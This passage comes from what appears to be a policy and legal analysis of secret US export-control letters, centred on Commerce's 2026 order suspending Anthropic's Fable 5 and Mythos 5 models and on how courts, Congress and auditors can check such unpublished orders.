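The control limited the stockpile because it took effect immediately. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter before the restriction and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Data Center Revenue Surges to $39.1B Despite China Export Hit* reported that the company expected to lose a further $8 billion in the next quarter. These figures may not cover the same orders as the $16 billion, but they suggest that the restriction stopped about twice as much as got through. Nvidia complained on its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that it had received no grace period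 to sell its inventory. An interim final rule with no grace period would have had nearly the same effect, and either instrument would have stopped more chips if BIS had used it in February.

Officials have good reason to keep a restriction quiet while they prepare it, but they can still publish it on the day it binds. News of the preparation may leak anyway. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the November 2026 rule before its release, citing two people familiar with the process. A private letter can leak in the same way while officials are still discussing it.

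Buyers can also react to the news without any leak. On 12 November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia computing capacity abroad and that grey-market traders were hoarding chips. Both feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would lead to tougher controls. The rule's terms limited the reservations more than surprise could have, because a reservation made in early November is of little use if the data center needs a license within 90 days to keep serving the customer. Neither a rule nor a letter can recover chips that traders have already hidden in China.

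A secret letter sent to only a few companies can even make stockpiling easier, because buyers can still buy from sellers that have not received one, as they could from server makers in 2022.

### Letters about a suspect customer

Targeting lets an instrument fit one company's facts, but secrecy can add a separate advantage. If BIS believes that a Chinese buyer is a front for a military laboratory, naming the buyer publicly might reveal what US intelligence knows or prompt the people behind it to start again under another name. It would also seriously harm an innocent company if BIS were mistaken.

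The need to act quickly is the strongest argument for a confidential export letter, although secrecy protects less than it seems to. The buyer learns that something is wrong when its supplier stops shipping, while other suppliers, who might also have refused to sell, learn nothing. After the 2021 letter to Cadence about a Chinese chip design center, other exporters had no public warning for almost eight months. BIS could reduce the risk of those suppliers selling to the buyer by writing to every likely supplier at once.

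The argument does not apply to letters about a whole class of products. The H20 restriction and the 2025 restrictions on chip-design software did not depend on a hidden customer's identity, so BIS had no suspect to tip off.

### Keeping a dangerous flaw out of print

Software security already has a method for keeping the details of a flaw secret without hiding that it exists. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a date for publishing it, often 90 days later, to give the maker time to write a fix. In the meantime, either of them can announce that a flaw exists and which product it affects, then publish the technical details once users have had a chance to install the fix. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days, and in 2025 it began announcing within a week of each report which product was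 affected and when the deadline would expire.

Commerce could have followed the same pattern by publishing an order that suspended Fable 5 over a reported way around its safeguards and putting the method in a confidential annex. The June letter needed no annex because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not described the jailbreak in it. Amazon's report needed protection, but the letter gave attackers nothing they could use when Bloomberg published it.

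OpenAI and Anthropic followed the same pattern in their joint statement on cryptography. But even such a bare announcement tells attackers where to look. That matters little when the order takes a hosted model offline. It matters much more when the flaw affects software that people must keep using, or when rival models that remain online probably share it. In those cases a regulator has good reason to delay the announcement as well, but only until a fix is available.

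### Taking a letter back

Brito doubted Wu's claim that agencies can usually retract a threat. He noted that Wu offered no evidence, and he expected regulators to stand by their threats to protect their reputations. BIS's record favors Wu. It withdrew the chip-design restrictions after forty days and the controls on Anthropic after eighteen, far sooner than it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. But BIS could have repealed that rule at any time through another interim final rule, so the delay reflects its priorities more than the form of the measure.

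Secrecy probably makes it easier for a regulator to back down, because officials who never published their reasons do not have to explain what has changed. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic, he credited an evaluation that outsiders have not seen. But officials who can back down easily also risk less embarrassment by sending a letter they cannot justify.

### How long a letter stays secret

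The best-known letters became public quickly. Anthropic announced the June letter the same evening, and Bloomberg published its text within four days. Nvidia announced the H20 restriction six days after the government informed it. Listed companies must generally tell investors about events that matter to the share price. Other recipients have reasons to disclose letters too. Anthropic, for example, could hardly have switched off two models without telling its customers why.

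Some letters stay hidden for much longer. The account of the 2021 letter to Cadence comes from a criminal case filed in 2025. The letter that reportedly barred Nvidia from selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries became public only when an Nvidia official mentioned it to Reuters. A small private supplier with no shareholders to inform may never disclose its letter. BIS publishes no count of the letters, so nobody outside the government can say whether the quick disclosures are typical.

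Even a prompt disclosure leaves a lot out. Nvidia (2025) told investors which countries and companies the H20 requirement covered, that it applied to any chip matching the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, and that it would last indefinitely. The government cited a risk of diversion, not evidence that anyone had diverted a chip. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a reprinted Reuters report, noted that it was unclear how many licenses, if any, the government would grant.

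The filing disclosed which chips the control covered, where it applied and that it was already in force. That was most of what a Chinese buyer needed to look for a way around the control, but not enough for a competitor to find out whether the same standard applied to its own chips, or for a member of Congress to judge whether the risk was real.

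## What does secrecy cost in predictability, equal treatment and legitimacy?

The one company that has to obey a private letter has its full text, so the usual objection to secret law, that people cannot obey rules they have never seen, largely doesn't apply. Most of the harm falls on others, such as competitors who have to guess at the standard and customers who lose a product.

### Why law needs publicity

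In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued for public law through the story of Rex, an inept king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. The blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists them. Rex fails, for example, if he decides every issue ad hoc or changes his rules so often that nobody can plan around them. He also fails if he does not publicize his rules or at least make them available "to the affected party".

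An is-informed letter passes that last test, because BIS tells the affected company in writing what it now needs a license to do. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic did worse on two others. It was ad hoc, because no export control had covered the two models before. It also came close to what Fuller objected to in rules that demand conduct beyond the affected party's powers, because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

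Fuller did allow for some secrecy. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* (Benjamin, 2017) quotes a passage from *The Morality of Law* in which Fuller accepted that a legislature might have to hide spending on a new weapon out of "grim necessity". He could imagine no emergency that would justify hiding a law that created a new crime or changed the requirements for a valid will. An is-informed letter can make an otherwise lawful sale a crime, so it seems to be the kind of secret law he rejected, but BIS has warned the company that might commit the crime. His argument applies better to the standard behind the letter, because the public doesn't know what BIS treats as an "unacceptable risk" and the recipient may not know either.

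Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2009 that secret law does harm even when nobody breaks it unknowingly. In his view, citizens of a democracy understand what their political community stands for partly through its laws, so a secret law leaves them ignorant of what their government does in their name. This objection applies to a private letter regardless of what the recipient knows. It is weak when the letter concerns a single Chinese customer, because such a letter tells citizens little about their country, and much stronger when the letter decides who in the world may use an American AI model.

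Nelson (2019), in *Secret Law Revisited*, builds on Kutz by separating secret law from law that is merely obscure. He argues that obscurity need not be a problem unless it works against what citizens plainly need to know. BIS left the license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in print while exporters doubted that it still applied, which is a good example of problematic obscurity.

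The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill found secret law in all three branches of the US government. Just Security's *Secret Law, Targeting, and the Problem of Standards* quotes his definition of it as "legal authorities that require compliance that are classified or otherwise unpublished". He examined the classified documents that accompany some public laws passed by Congress, and found a recent spike in provisions that might give those documents legal force. Rudesill accepts that some secret law is unavoidable. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), he proposed that the Justice Department announce when it issues a new secret opinion, that Congress see all secret law, and that each secret law expire or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years.

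His definition covers an is-informed letter, which is binding and unpublished. Read literally, it might also cover a sealed search warrant, which few people would call secret law. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, writes that nobody objects when a judge seals one warrant, but that it would be intolerable to keep secret the law that governs searches. An is-informed letter is like a sealed warrant if it applies a published standard to one suspicious customer, but it is closer to secret law if it adopts a new reading of the regulations, because that reading may apply to other companies too.

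Manes proposes five tests of how objectionable a secret law is, and holds that it becomes more so as it approaches the extreme on any of them. They can be applied to two letters from BIS and its parent department:

| Test | 2021 letter to Cadence | June 2026 letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on outsiders | One Chinese customer | Every user of two AI models |
| Novelty | Established use of the power | First use against hosted AI models |
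| Detail available to the public | None at first | Full text, without supporting evidence |
| Duration of secrecy | Over three years | Hours for its existence, four days for its text |
| Depth of secrecy | Its existence was secret | Only the evidence is still secret |

The test of depth resembles the distinction in Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* between deep secrets, whose existence outsiders do not suspect, and shallow ones, where people know that officials are withholding something. The Cadence letter was a deep secret for years, yet the Anthropic letter is harder to defend because it cut off far more people and nobody could have foreseen it from the published rules. How long officials hide a letter is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does.

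### Guessing what the regulator wants

A competitor that hears about a letter has to work out whether the same demand applies to its own products. Parrillo's study of published guidance helps explain how the competitor is likely to react. He conducted 135 interviews between September 2016 and July 2017. Of the interviewees, 48 percent worked in industry, 26 percent were career agency officials and 19 percent came from advocacy groups and unions. More than half of those outside the agencies had previously worked in one. Parrillo started with well-connected people, then followed referrals from them and from some of the people they named. This method is good for learning about unwritten expectations, but it cannot measure how common they are.

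A firm that needs an important approval and cannot be sure of getting it quickly has an incentive to follow "whatever the agency's wishes appear to be".

A firm can read published guidance and ask for an exception. If the agency has written only to a rival, the firm has to guess what the agency wants, and it may hold back more than the agency would require or postpone a product until it learns more. The effects of excessive caution are hard to measure because companies seldom announce that they dropped a sale for fear of receiving a letter.

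AI developers were in this position after the Anthropic order. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described growing concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene. Bloomberg had published Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter by then, but it did not help other developers much because it set no capability threshold and named no test that a company could run on its own model. The copy that Anthropic received did not state the standard either.

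Officials can reply that published rules may be just as vague. The public regulations use the term "unacceptable risk" without defining it. Manes credits Jonathan Hafetz with showing that secret laws are often fluid standards that expand officials' discretion. Publishing such a standard does not make it precise. Officials might add that a letter written for one company's circumstances could mislead other companies that read it as general advice.

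These are fair points about any single letter, but a series of published letters would gradually clarify a vague standard, as court decisions do, because readers could see which facts had led BIS to act and which had not. If the letters are private, the standard stays just as unclear to exporters however many BIS sends.

### Different duties for rivals

Agencies have their own reasons to treat companies alike. Parrillo found that when one firm gets permission to depart from guidance, its competitors protest and may ask for the same exception. Some may lose trust in the agency's fairness and cooperate less, which weakens the whole program. Journalists, advocacy groups and members of Congress may suspect favoritism. Agencies therefore often refuse all exceptions, which can seem stubborn to the firm that asked.

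Parrillo prefers what he calls principled flexibility, in which an agency explains each exception in writing, makes the explanation available to its staff and the public, and treats similar cases the same way afterwards. This takes money and staff time. Many agencies also require a senior official to approve each exception, and those officials are busy and often know little about the details.

BIS cannot ensure equal treatment through private letters, because a competitor has to know about an exception before it can ask for the same one. Similarly, Commerce published no criteria for the list of more than 100 institutions that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June 2026, so an organization left off the list had no way to argue that it resembled one that was on it.

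Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a decision on the merits from a punishment. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, then sought to declare it a supply chain risk, an unprecedented step against a US company. Anthropic was already challenging that in two federal courts when the Commerce Department sent its June letter.

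The evidence on whether the letter was retaliation is mixed. Commerce acted against one company and gave no supporting facts. The cybersecurity experts who wrote in Anthropic's support, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, called its Mythos models "not uniquely good" at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. If they were right, the government had treated similar models differently. But Anthropic itself had warned for months that these models were unusually dangerous, and Amazon had just reported a way around the safeguards. Commerce also withdrew the controls after eighteen days, which would be strange if it were retaliating, and officials asked OpenAI to restrict its next model too.

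Commerce could have answered much of the suspicion by publishing how other companies' models performed on the same assessment. If its decision was sound, its silence also hurts the government, because officials cannot prove that they acted on the merits. Judges could at least rule on the Pentagon's formal designations. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a divided appeals court upheld a parallel one under a different law, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

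When a rule is public, a company that officials single out can point to competitors who did the same thing. A company with a private letter may not know whether its competitors have one, so it may be unable to make that comparison. Publishing a rule does not guarantee equal treatment, however, because officials still choose whom to investigate.

They can also argue that private correction protects a company's reputation. A mistaken warning does little damage if customers never see it, whereas a public accusation may keep hurting the company after officials drop it. This is a good reason to keep quiet about suspected misconduct, or about a customer who may be innocent, but a poor reason to hide a restriction on a type of chip or AI model, which does not accuse the company of anything. Exporters may also value equal treatment more than discretion. The recipients who complained about BIS letters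 in 2023 objected that rivals had not received them.

### Customers of a withdrawn model

Lutnick addressed all three of his letters to Anthropic, not to the businesses that had built products on Fable 5. Spencer Fane's lawyers pointed out that Commerce imposed and lifted the controls without notifying these customers or asking for their views. The interruption was also awkward for their contracts because it lasted eighteen days, longer than the short outages that suppliers usually compensate with service credits but shorter than the long ones that usually allow customers to terminate.

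The lawyers advised companies to rewrite their agreements so that force majeure clauses, which excuse a party when something beyond its control prevents performance, expressly cover the sudden loss of a model because of government action. The clauses should also settle how quickly the supplier must move the customer to another model, and what happens to deadlines in the meantime. If the government causes an interruption, the customer's remedies should increase over time, starting with notice and lower fees, then help with migration, and finally a right to terminate. Some customers might also require proof that the supplier can substitute another model.

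Contracts should also cover conditions that the government attaches when it restores a model. After the June dispute, Anthropic's new classifier interrupted harmless programming work more often, so a customer could get its model back and find it less useful. Spencer Fane recommended deciding in advance whether such a change counts as a material change in service, who pays for new safeguards, and whether the supplier must compensate customers if it breaks its commitments to the government. A compensation clause would be hard to enforce against Anthropic because the detailed terms of its commitments are not public.

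One suggestion is that suppliers declare that they face no pending or threatened is-informed letter, and promise to tell customers promptly if one arrives. Such a clause would give customers some of the notice that an official journal provides. It works only if the supplier is free to disclose the letter, as Anthropic was, whereas a bank may not disclose an examiner's finding. The clause would have given customers little extra time in June, when the letter came about four hours after the government's first reported deadline.

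This advice comes from one law firm, which also sells contract drafting, and it would mainly help customers large enough to negotiate. A small software company generally has to accept the supplier's standard terms. Better contracts can also only determine which company bears the loss, and cannot give a customer a hearing at the Commerce Department.

Secrecy made more difference after the models came back than when they were cut off. Officials have a strong answer to the complaint about notice, because an emergency rule in the *Federal Register* could have cut off the same customers just as suddenly. But Commerce has not explained what would lead it to reimpose the controls, so customers cannot estimate the chance of another shutdown. They have to pay for a backup they may never need or risk losing the service again.

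### Reasons and trust

People sometimes accept a decision that goes against them if they think an authority reached it fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler found evidence of this in a survey of 1,575 Chicago residents, reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Their views of whether the police and courts were legitimate depended more on fair procedure than on getting the result they wanted.

*Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), an article in the Yale Law Journal, explains that public reasons let people affected by a rule assess it, and can also improve decisions, deter abuse and keep officials closer to the law. Some of these benefits remain when the reasons are private, because an official who must justify a letter to a skeptical colleague may still notice a weak argument. But the companies and customers affected by the decision cannot assess those reasons.

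Experiments give only qualified support to the idea that openness creates trust. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues ran similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea for *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013). Transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust in both countries, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. These results suggest that seeing how a government works can disappoint people.

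A more useful study for private letters is *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), in which Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues gave participants descriptions of school decisions made with varying degrees of openness. Openness could make people more willing to accept the procedure, but officials could often achieve as much by deciding behind closed doors and carefully justifying the decision afterwards. Open proceedings did better only when the discussion came close to a democratic ideal.

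Neither experiment involved a regulator writing to a company, and the participants had no business at stake, so the results only suggest that a regulator could keep its deliberations private without losing much trust if it explained its decisions afterwards. Commerce gave no such explanation in Anthropic's case, either when it imposed the controls or when it withdrew them.

Officials may rarely feel they need to justify the secrecy itself. Benjamin distinguishes direct secrecy, in which the government deliberately withholds information, from indirect secrecy, in which it leaves an activity outside the usual openness rules. Her examples of indirect secrecy include work that agencies hand to private contractors. Most is-informed letters also seem to be indirectly secret, since a letter stays private unless someone decides to publish it.

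Secrecy makes a regulator's good results hard to see, as well as its reasoning. That matters because, as officials might argue, the public may care more about whether a regulator prevents harm than about how it explains itself. If a private letter stops a Chinese weapons laboratory from getting a chip, the public will probably never hear of it, whereas people noticed when Fable 5 went offline.

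## Who can check an order that is not published?

Even if the public cannot judge a private export letter or request to an AI company, judges, members of Congress, inspectors general and, less formally, reporters might be able to. These are the forums that could hold officials accountable in Bovens's sense, and they differ mostly in what they can force officials to hand over.

### What a court may review

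A company that objects to a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency then has to produce the record behind its decision, and the judge can set the decision aside if it was arbitrary or the evidence did not support it. ECRA takes nearly all of Commerce's export decisions out of this kind of review, because section 4821(a) of Title 50 exempts "the functions exercised" under ECRA from the Act's provisions on judicial review. A company that receives an is-informed letter therefore cannot ask a judge under that Act whether BIS had good evidence of an "unacceptable risk".

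Courts can still hear two kinds of claim. One is that the order violates the Constitution, for example by punishing a company for its speech. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which concerned an employee fired by the CIA, the Supreme Court held that a statute does not bar constitutional claims unless Congress clearly says so. The other is that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond the powers Congress gave it.

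Claims of the second kind rarely succeed. The clearest example is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Commerce had put Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region, on the Entity List for using forced labor. The company denied this and sued, arguing that Congress had told Commerce to list foreign companies over threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, without mentioning human rights.

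The judges ruled against Changji, holding that a plaintiff must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary mistake in reading the law is not enough. They repeated an earlier court's description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate attempt with little chance of success, and gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy. Eleven days earlier, the same court had rejected FedEx's challenge to strict liability for export violations, finding that FedEx did "not come close" to meeting the standard, according to Justia's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022).

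The best argument against the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, that answering a prompt does not export a model, is weak under this test. Critics based it mainly on BIS's own regulations and advisory opinions, but the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an *ultra vires* claim at all. Commerce could therefore have won even if it had misread its regulations. A plaintiff might do better with section 4817 of the statute, one of the two provisions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited, because skipping a procedure that Congress prescribed is closer to breaking a specific command. Lutnick could then fall back on the other provision, which concerns military intelligence.

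The same court demands more when the Administrative Procedure Act applies. In August 2026 it partly overturned a Pentagon victory over a drone maker that the department had labeled a Chinese military company, because there was no publicly stated rationale for the decision, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*. That case also involved national security, so the subject alone does not explain why courts ask so little of BIS; Congress chose the lighter review when it wrote ECRA.

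### Who may sue

A plaintiff also needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the government's action caused and that a ruling could repair. The recipient of a letter has standing. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that many others do too, at least to challenge the payments attached to Nvidia's licenses for China. Dong includes rival chipmakers such as Huawei, cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, American buyers whose orders arrive late, and states, because Nvidia's payments to Washington reduce the company income they can tax.

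Dong, who works for the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, also thinks such a case could pass the test that FedEx and Changji failed, because ECRA's ban on license fees is more specific than any prohibition the earlier plaintiffs could cite. The argument is stronger for the H20 payments than for the H200 tariff.

Causation is the weaker part. A rival of Nvidia loses business because Commerce granted the licenses, so it has to show that Commerce would not have granted them without the payment. Dong relies on President Trump's public remarks that he gave the release in return for money. If Trump had kept quiet, a competitor would have had an unpublished "expectation" and no evidence of what the payment had secured. Secrecy makes causation even harder to show for anyone hurt by an is-informed letter. A Chinese buyer whose order never arrives, for example, may be unable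 to find out whether BIS or the supplier decided to stop it.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic's customers did not have this problem in June, because the company told them why it had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One of them, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada, so the letter covered them.

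Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That wording reflects the legal test, under which a judge can grant a preliminary injunction only to a plaintiff who is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without one. Changji had lost on the first condition.

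"Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access," Legion's lawyers wrote in the complaint, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. This was stronger evidence of causation than the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* had about the social media companies, because Anthropic had acted on a binding letter that threatened penalties.

On the merits, Legion argued that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, and that all frontier models could find flaws in software. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed that the order exceeded ECRA, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which governs most US sanctions. Two of these claims had obvious weaknesses. ECRA's exemption barred the Administrative Procedure Act claim unless Legion could persuade the judge that an order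 outside ECRA's limits was not a function "exercised under" it. Harvard Law Review noted Legion's argument that the sanctions statute's protection for trade in "informational materials" covered the models, but ECRA has no such protection, and Lutnick had not relied on the sanctions statute.

No judge ruled on the dispute. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once it regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Spencer Fane's criticism of Lutnick's third letter therefore came from lawyers for one side.

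Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man pursue his lawsuit over the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back. Commerce had gone further by expressly reserving the right to reimpose the controls. But Legion was a small company with a working product again, and it had little to gain from paying lawyers to settle the question for everyone else. An agency that can lift an order within three weeks can therefore avoid a ruling on most such orders, whether or not it intends to.

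### Why recipients rarely sue

While Legion called the harm existential, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Anthropic is willing to litigate, since it was already suing the Pentagon and continued that case after losing on appeal in September.

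The difference is probably what each department could still take away. The Pentagon had already made its designation, and Anthropic had little hope of winning the contracts back by keeping quiet. Commerce controlled the license Anthropic needed to sell its two best models to anyone, and would also have a say over its next ones. Talks produced a partial restoration in two weeks, whereas a lawsuit would have had to meet the *ultra vires* standard while Fable 5 stayed offline.

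FedEx and Changji had similarly little to lose. FedEx delivers packages and does not depend on BIS for permission to sell its products, and Changji was already on the Entity List. Chipmakers have more to lose, because they may have many license applications waiting at any time. An annoyed official could delay those applications without refusing them. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, so an applicant could not easily tell retaliation from an ordinary delay.

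Another reason for the lack of lawsuits is that some recipients think their letters are justified. A supplier may be glad to learn that its customer is a front for a Chinese military university. But a court can review a letter only if someone sues, and the companies best placed to sue are the ones that most need the agency's goodwill.

### Letters from Congress and duties to Congress

On 18 June a bipartisan group of House members wrote to Lutnick asking for the legal and technical basis of the Anthropic order, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, which had not confirmed who signed the letter. This is probably the letter about section 4817 that Representative Sam Liccardo's office released. Lutnick does not seem to have answered in public. The closest to an answer was the July testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

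Lutnick could ignore the letter because no law requires an agency to reply to a member of Congress. A committee can issue a subpoena, but normally only if the majority party agrees. If an official defies it, the committee can vote for contempt, and the Justice Department, which belongs to the same administration, then decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also apply slower pressure, such as cutting a budget or holding up a nomination. Members can ask follow-up questions at a hearing, which may be why Kessler's testimony revealed more than any of the published correspondence.

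A statutory duty is different because officials break the law if they say nothing. Under ECRA, BIS must send Congress an annual report, and Commerce must open its license files to committee leaders who ask. On 23 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren invoked her statutory power to demand information about the enforcement of controls on AI chips. On 29 July, she sent Lutnick and Kessler a broader letter about how BIS was being run, in which she could mostly only "request" information.

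Warren (2026) asked, among other things, why BIS was processing fewer applications, whether Kessler was reviewing files personally and whether the committees that settle disputes between departments were still meeting. She gave BIS two weeks to answer. The last question is relevant to the later report that Kessler had told staff to approve chip exports over other departments' objections, because those departments need a working committee to hear their appeals.

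Only one item on her list, the annual report for 2024, was something Congress had already ordered BIS to produce. She was still asking for it although BIS had published the 2025 edition. So a legal duty to report does not guarantee that Congress gets the report, but it lets outsiders see that one is missing. With an ordinary letter, outsiders cannot see that a reply is overdue unless the letter's author publishes it. The duty's usefulness also depends on what the reports contain, and BIS's reports give totals of license applications but not of is-informed letters. Even a punctual report would not have shown Congress how often BIS uses those letters.

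Members of Congress who read the license files must keep them confidential, so Warren could not explain publicly what had alarmed her in the first H200 license. An official could fairly reply that oversight of confidential files ought to work this way, because elected members saw the file and a committee majority could release license data, as one did in November. But this leaves members of the minority, who have the most reason to criticize the administration, unable to publish what they read.

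### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general, the auditors inside federal agencies, can see more than almost anyone in Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from companies. They cannot reverse a decision, but they report to Congress and usually publish their findings. The FDIC's inspector general criticized the agency over its crypto letters more than a year before a lawsuit made the letters public. Warren got her information on Commerce's staff losses from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor.

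But auditors choose their subjects, and they usually start their reviews late. No law requires a review after an is-informed letter, although one is required after a costly bank failure. Inspectors general also have limited independence. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and that September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

An official who thinks a letter or license is improper can report it to an inspector general, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblowers' complaints, and keep legal protection against reprisals. That protection does not cover telling a reporter if a statute specifically forbids the disclosure, as ECRA's confidentiality clause probably does for license records. The law therefore sensibly steers whistleblowers toward auditors who can read the whole file, but they then depend on those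 auditors to act.

### How much came from leaks

Much of what the public knows about these instruments came from people who were not supposed to talk or who would speak only anonymously.

| What the public learned | How it came out | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The June 2026 letter to Anthropic | Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg published the text | Lutnick referred to it publicly when he withdrew it |
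| A limit of 75,000 H200 chips per Chinese customer | Press leak | License data from a House committee |
| The terms of the White House's August AI framework | People who had attended briefings | Officials confirmed only that the framework exists |
| Kessler's reported pressure on staff to speed up approvals | Three unnamed people | None |
| The NSA's request to pause cryptography research | Newspaper report | The companies described related precautions |

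Leaked documents have been much more useful than leaked accounts of conversations. The text of the June letter showed that Just Security had assumed the wrong legal authority. On the day Bloomberg published the letter, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former senior adviser at Commerce, thought it was "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict access through a chatbot at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Nobody could have found that problem without the wording. Accounts of that Friday's phone calls still conflict, because each side's unnamed sources support their own side.

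Congress depends on the same leaks. Warren took her licensing figures largely from BIS's annual reports, but she relied on unnamed sources in the press for her more serious allegations, including that BIS had refused to list more than 100 foreign companies flagged as security risks. The official papers that would prove or disprove this are confidential, and her letter was partly an attempt to find out whether the press reports were right.

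A leaker may expose a trade secret or an intelligence source along with a mistake, and defenders of confidentiality can cite this risk as a reason for stricter rules. None of the leaks in the table is known to have exposed either. Stricter rules would also affect people unevenly, because senior officials and large companies can brief reporters to suit themselves and seldom suffer for it, while a junior licensing officer risks a career. The stories that get out would then be the ones powerful people want told, and letters to small suppliers, whom no reporter follows, would stay hidden.

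### Apple and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal is a court for disputes of this kind. It hears complaints about state surveillance and can examine secret evidence without showing it to the public or even the complainant. In 2025 it had to decide whether a case could itself be kept secret.

In February of that year, The Washington Post reported that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had ordered Apple to provide access to customer data stored under its strongest encryption. Apple can't read that data itself. The order was reportedly a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A senior judge must approve such a notice before the government issues it, which is a stronger check than any on an is-informed letter. But the law forbids the recipient to reveal that the notice exists, so Apple could not announce the order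 as Anthropic announced its letter. Apple withdrew the encryption feature from new British users, without saying that it had received a notice, and brought a case to the tribunal.

The tribunal held a private hearing in March. The Home Office, citing national security, wanted even the names of the parties and the nature of the claim kept secret. News organizations and civil liberties groups, which knew of the hearing from press reports, objected. On 7 April the judges ruled that the "bare details" should be public. They did not accept that revealing them would harm national security, and wrote that holding the case in complete secrecy would be "the most fundamental interference with the principle of open justice". They neither confirmed nor denied the press reports about the order.

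The ruling officially confirmed little more than that Apple was challenging the Home Office over its power to issue these notices, which most newspaper readers already believed. It mattered because the tribunal separated the existence of the dispute from its sensitive contents and made the government justify secrecy for each. The tribunal can also rule on the law without confirming secrets, by assuming that the alleged facts are true and deciding whether the government's conduct would then be lawful.

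The public again learned about later events in the Apple case from a foreign official and a newspaper. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, which the British government had never publicly admitted making. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice, limited this time to British users' data.

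The two countries have nearly opposite gaps. Anthropic was free to publicize its letter, but no judge saw the risk assessment behind it. Apple had a tribunal that could see everything, but Apple could not tell its customers what it was fighting. An American judge could borrow the method of assumed facts, because whether a reply to a prompt counts as an export does not depend on anything classified. But under the *Changji* standard, the judge would ask only whether BIS had plainly broken a clear command, not whether it had read the law correctly.

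## What happens when regulators have to publish?

US regulators have made confidential files public several times, in some cases because Congress or a court forced them to. Researchers have measured what happened after regulators published bank enforcement orders and after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its letters to listed companies. In both cases officials did more once outsiders could read their work, but publication also harmed some of the banks.

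### Bank enforcement orders after 1989

A bank regulator can issue a formal enforcement order when private criticism has failed. Before 1989, regulators generally did not publish these orders, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*. Congress then required publication in a law passed after a wave of savings and loan failures.

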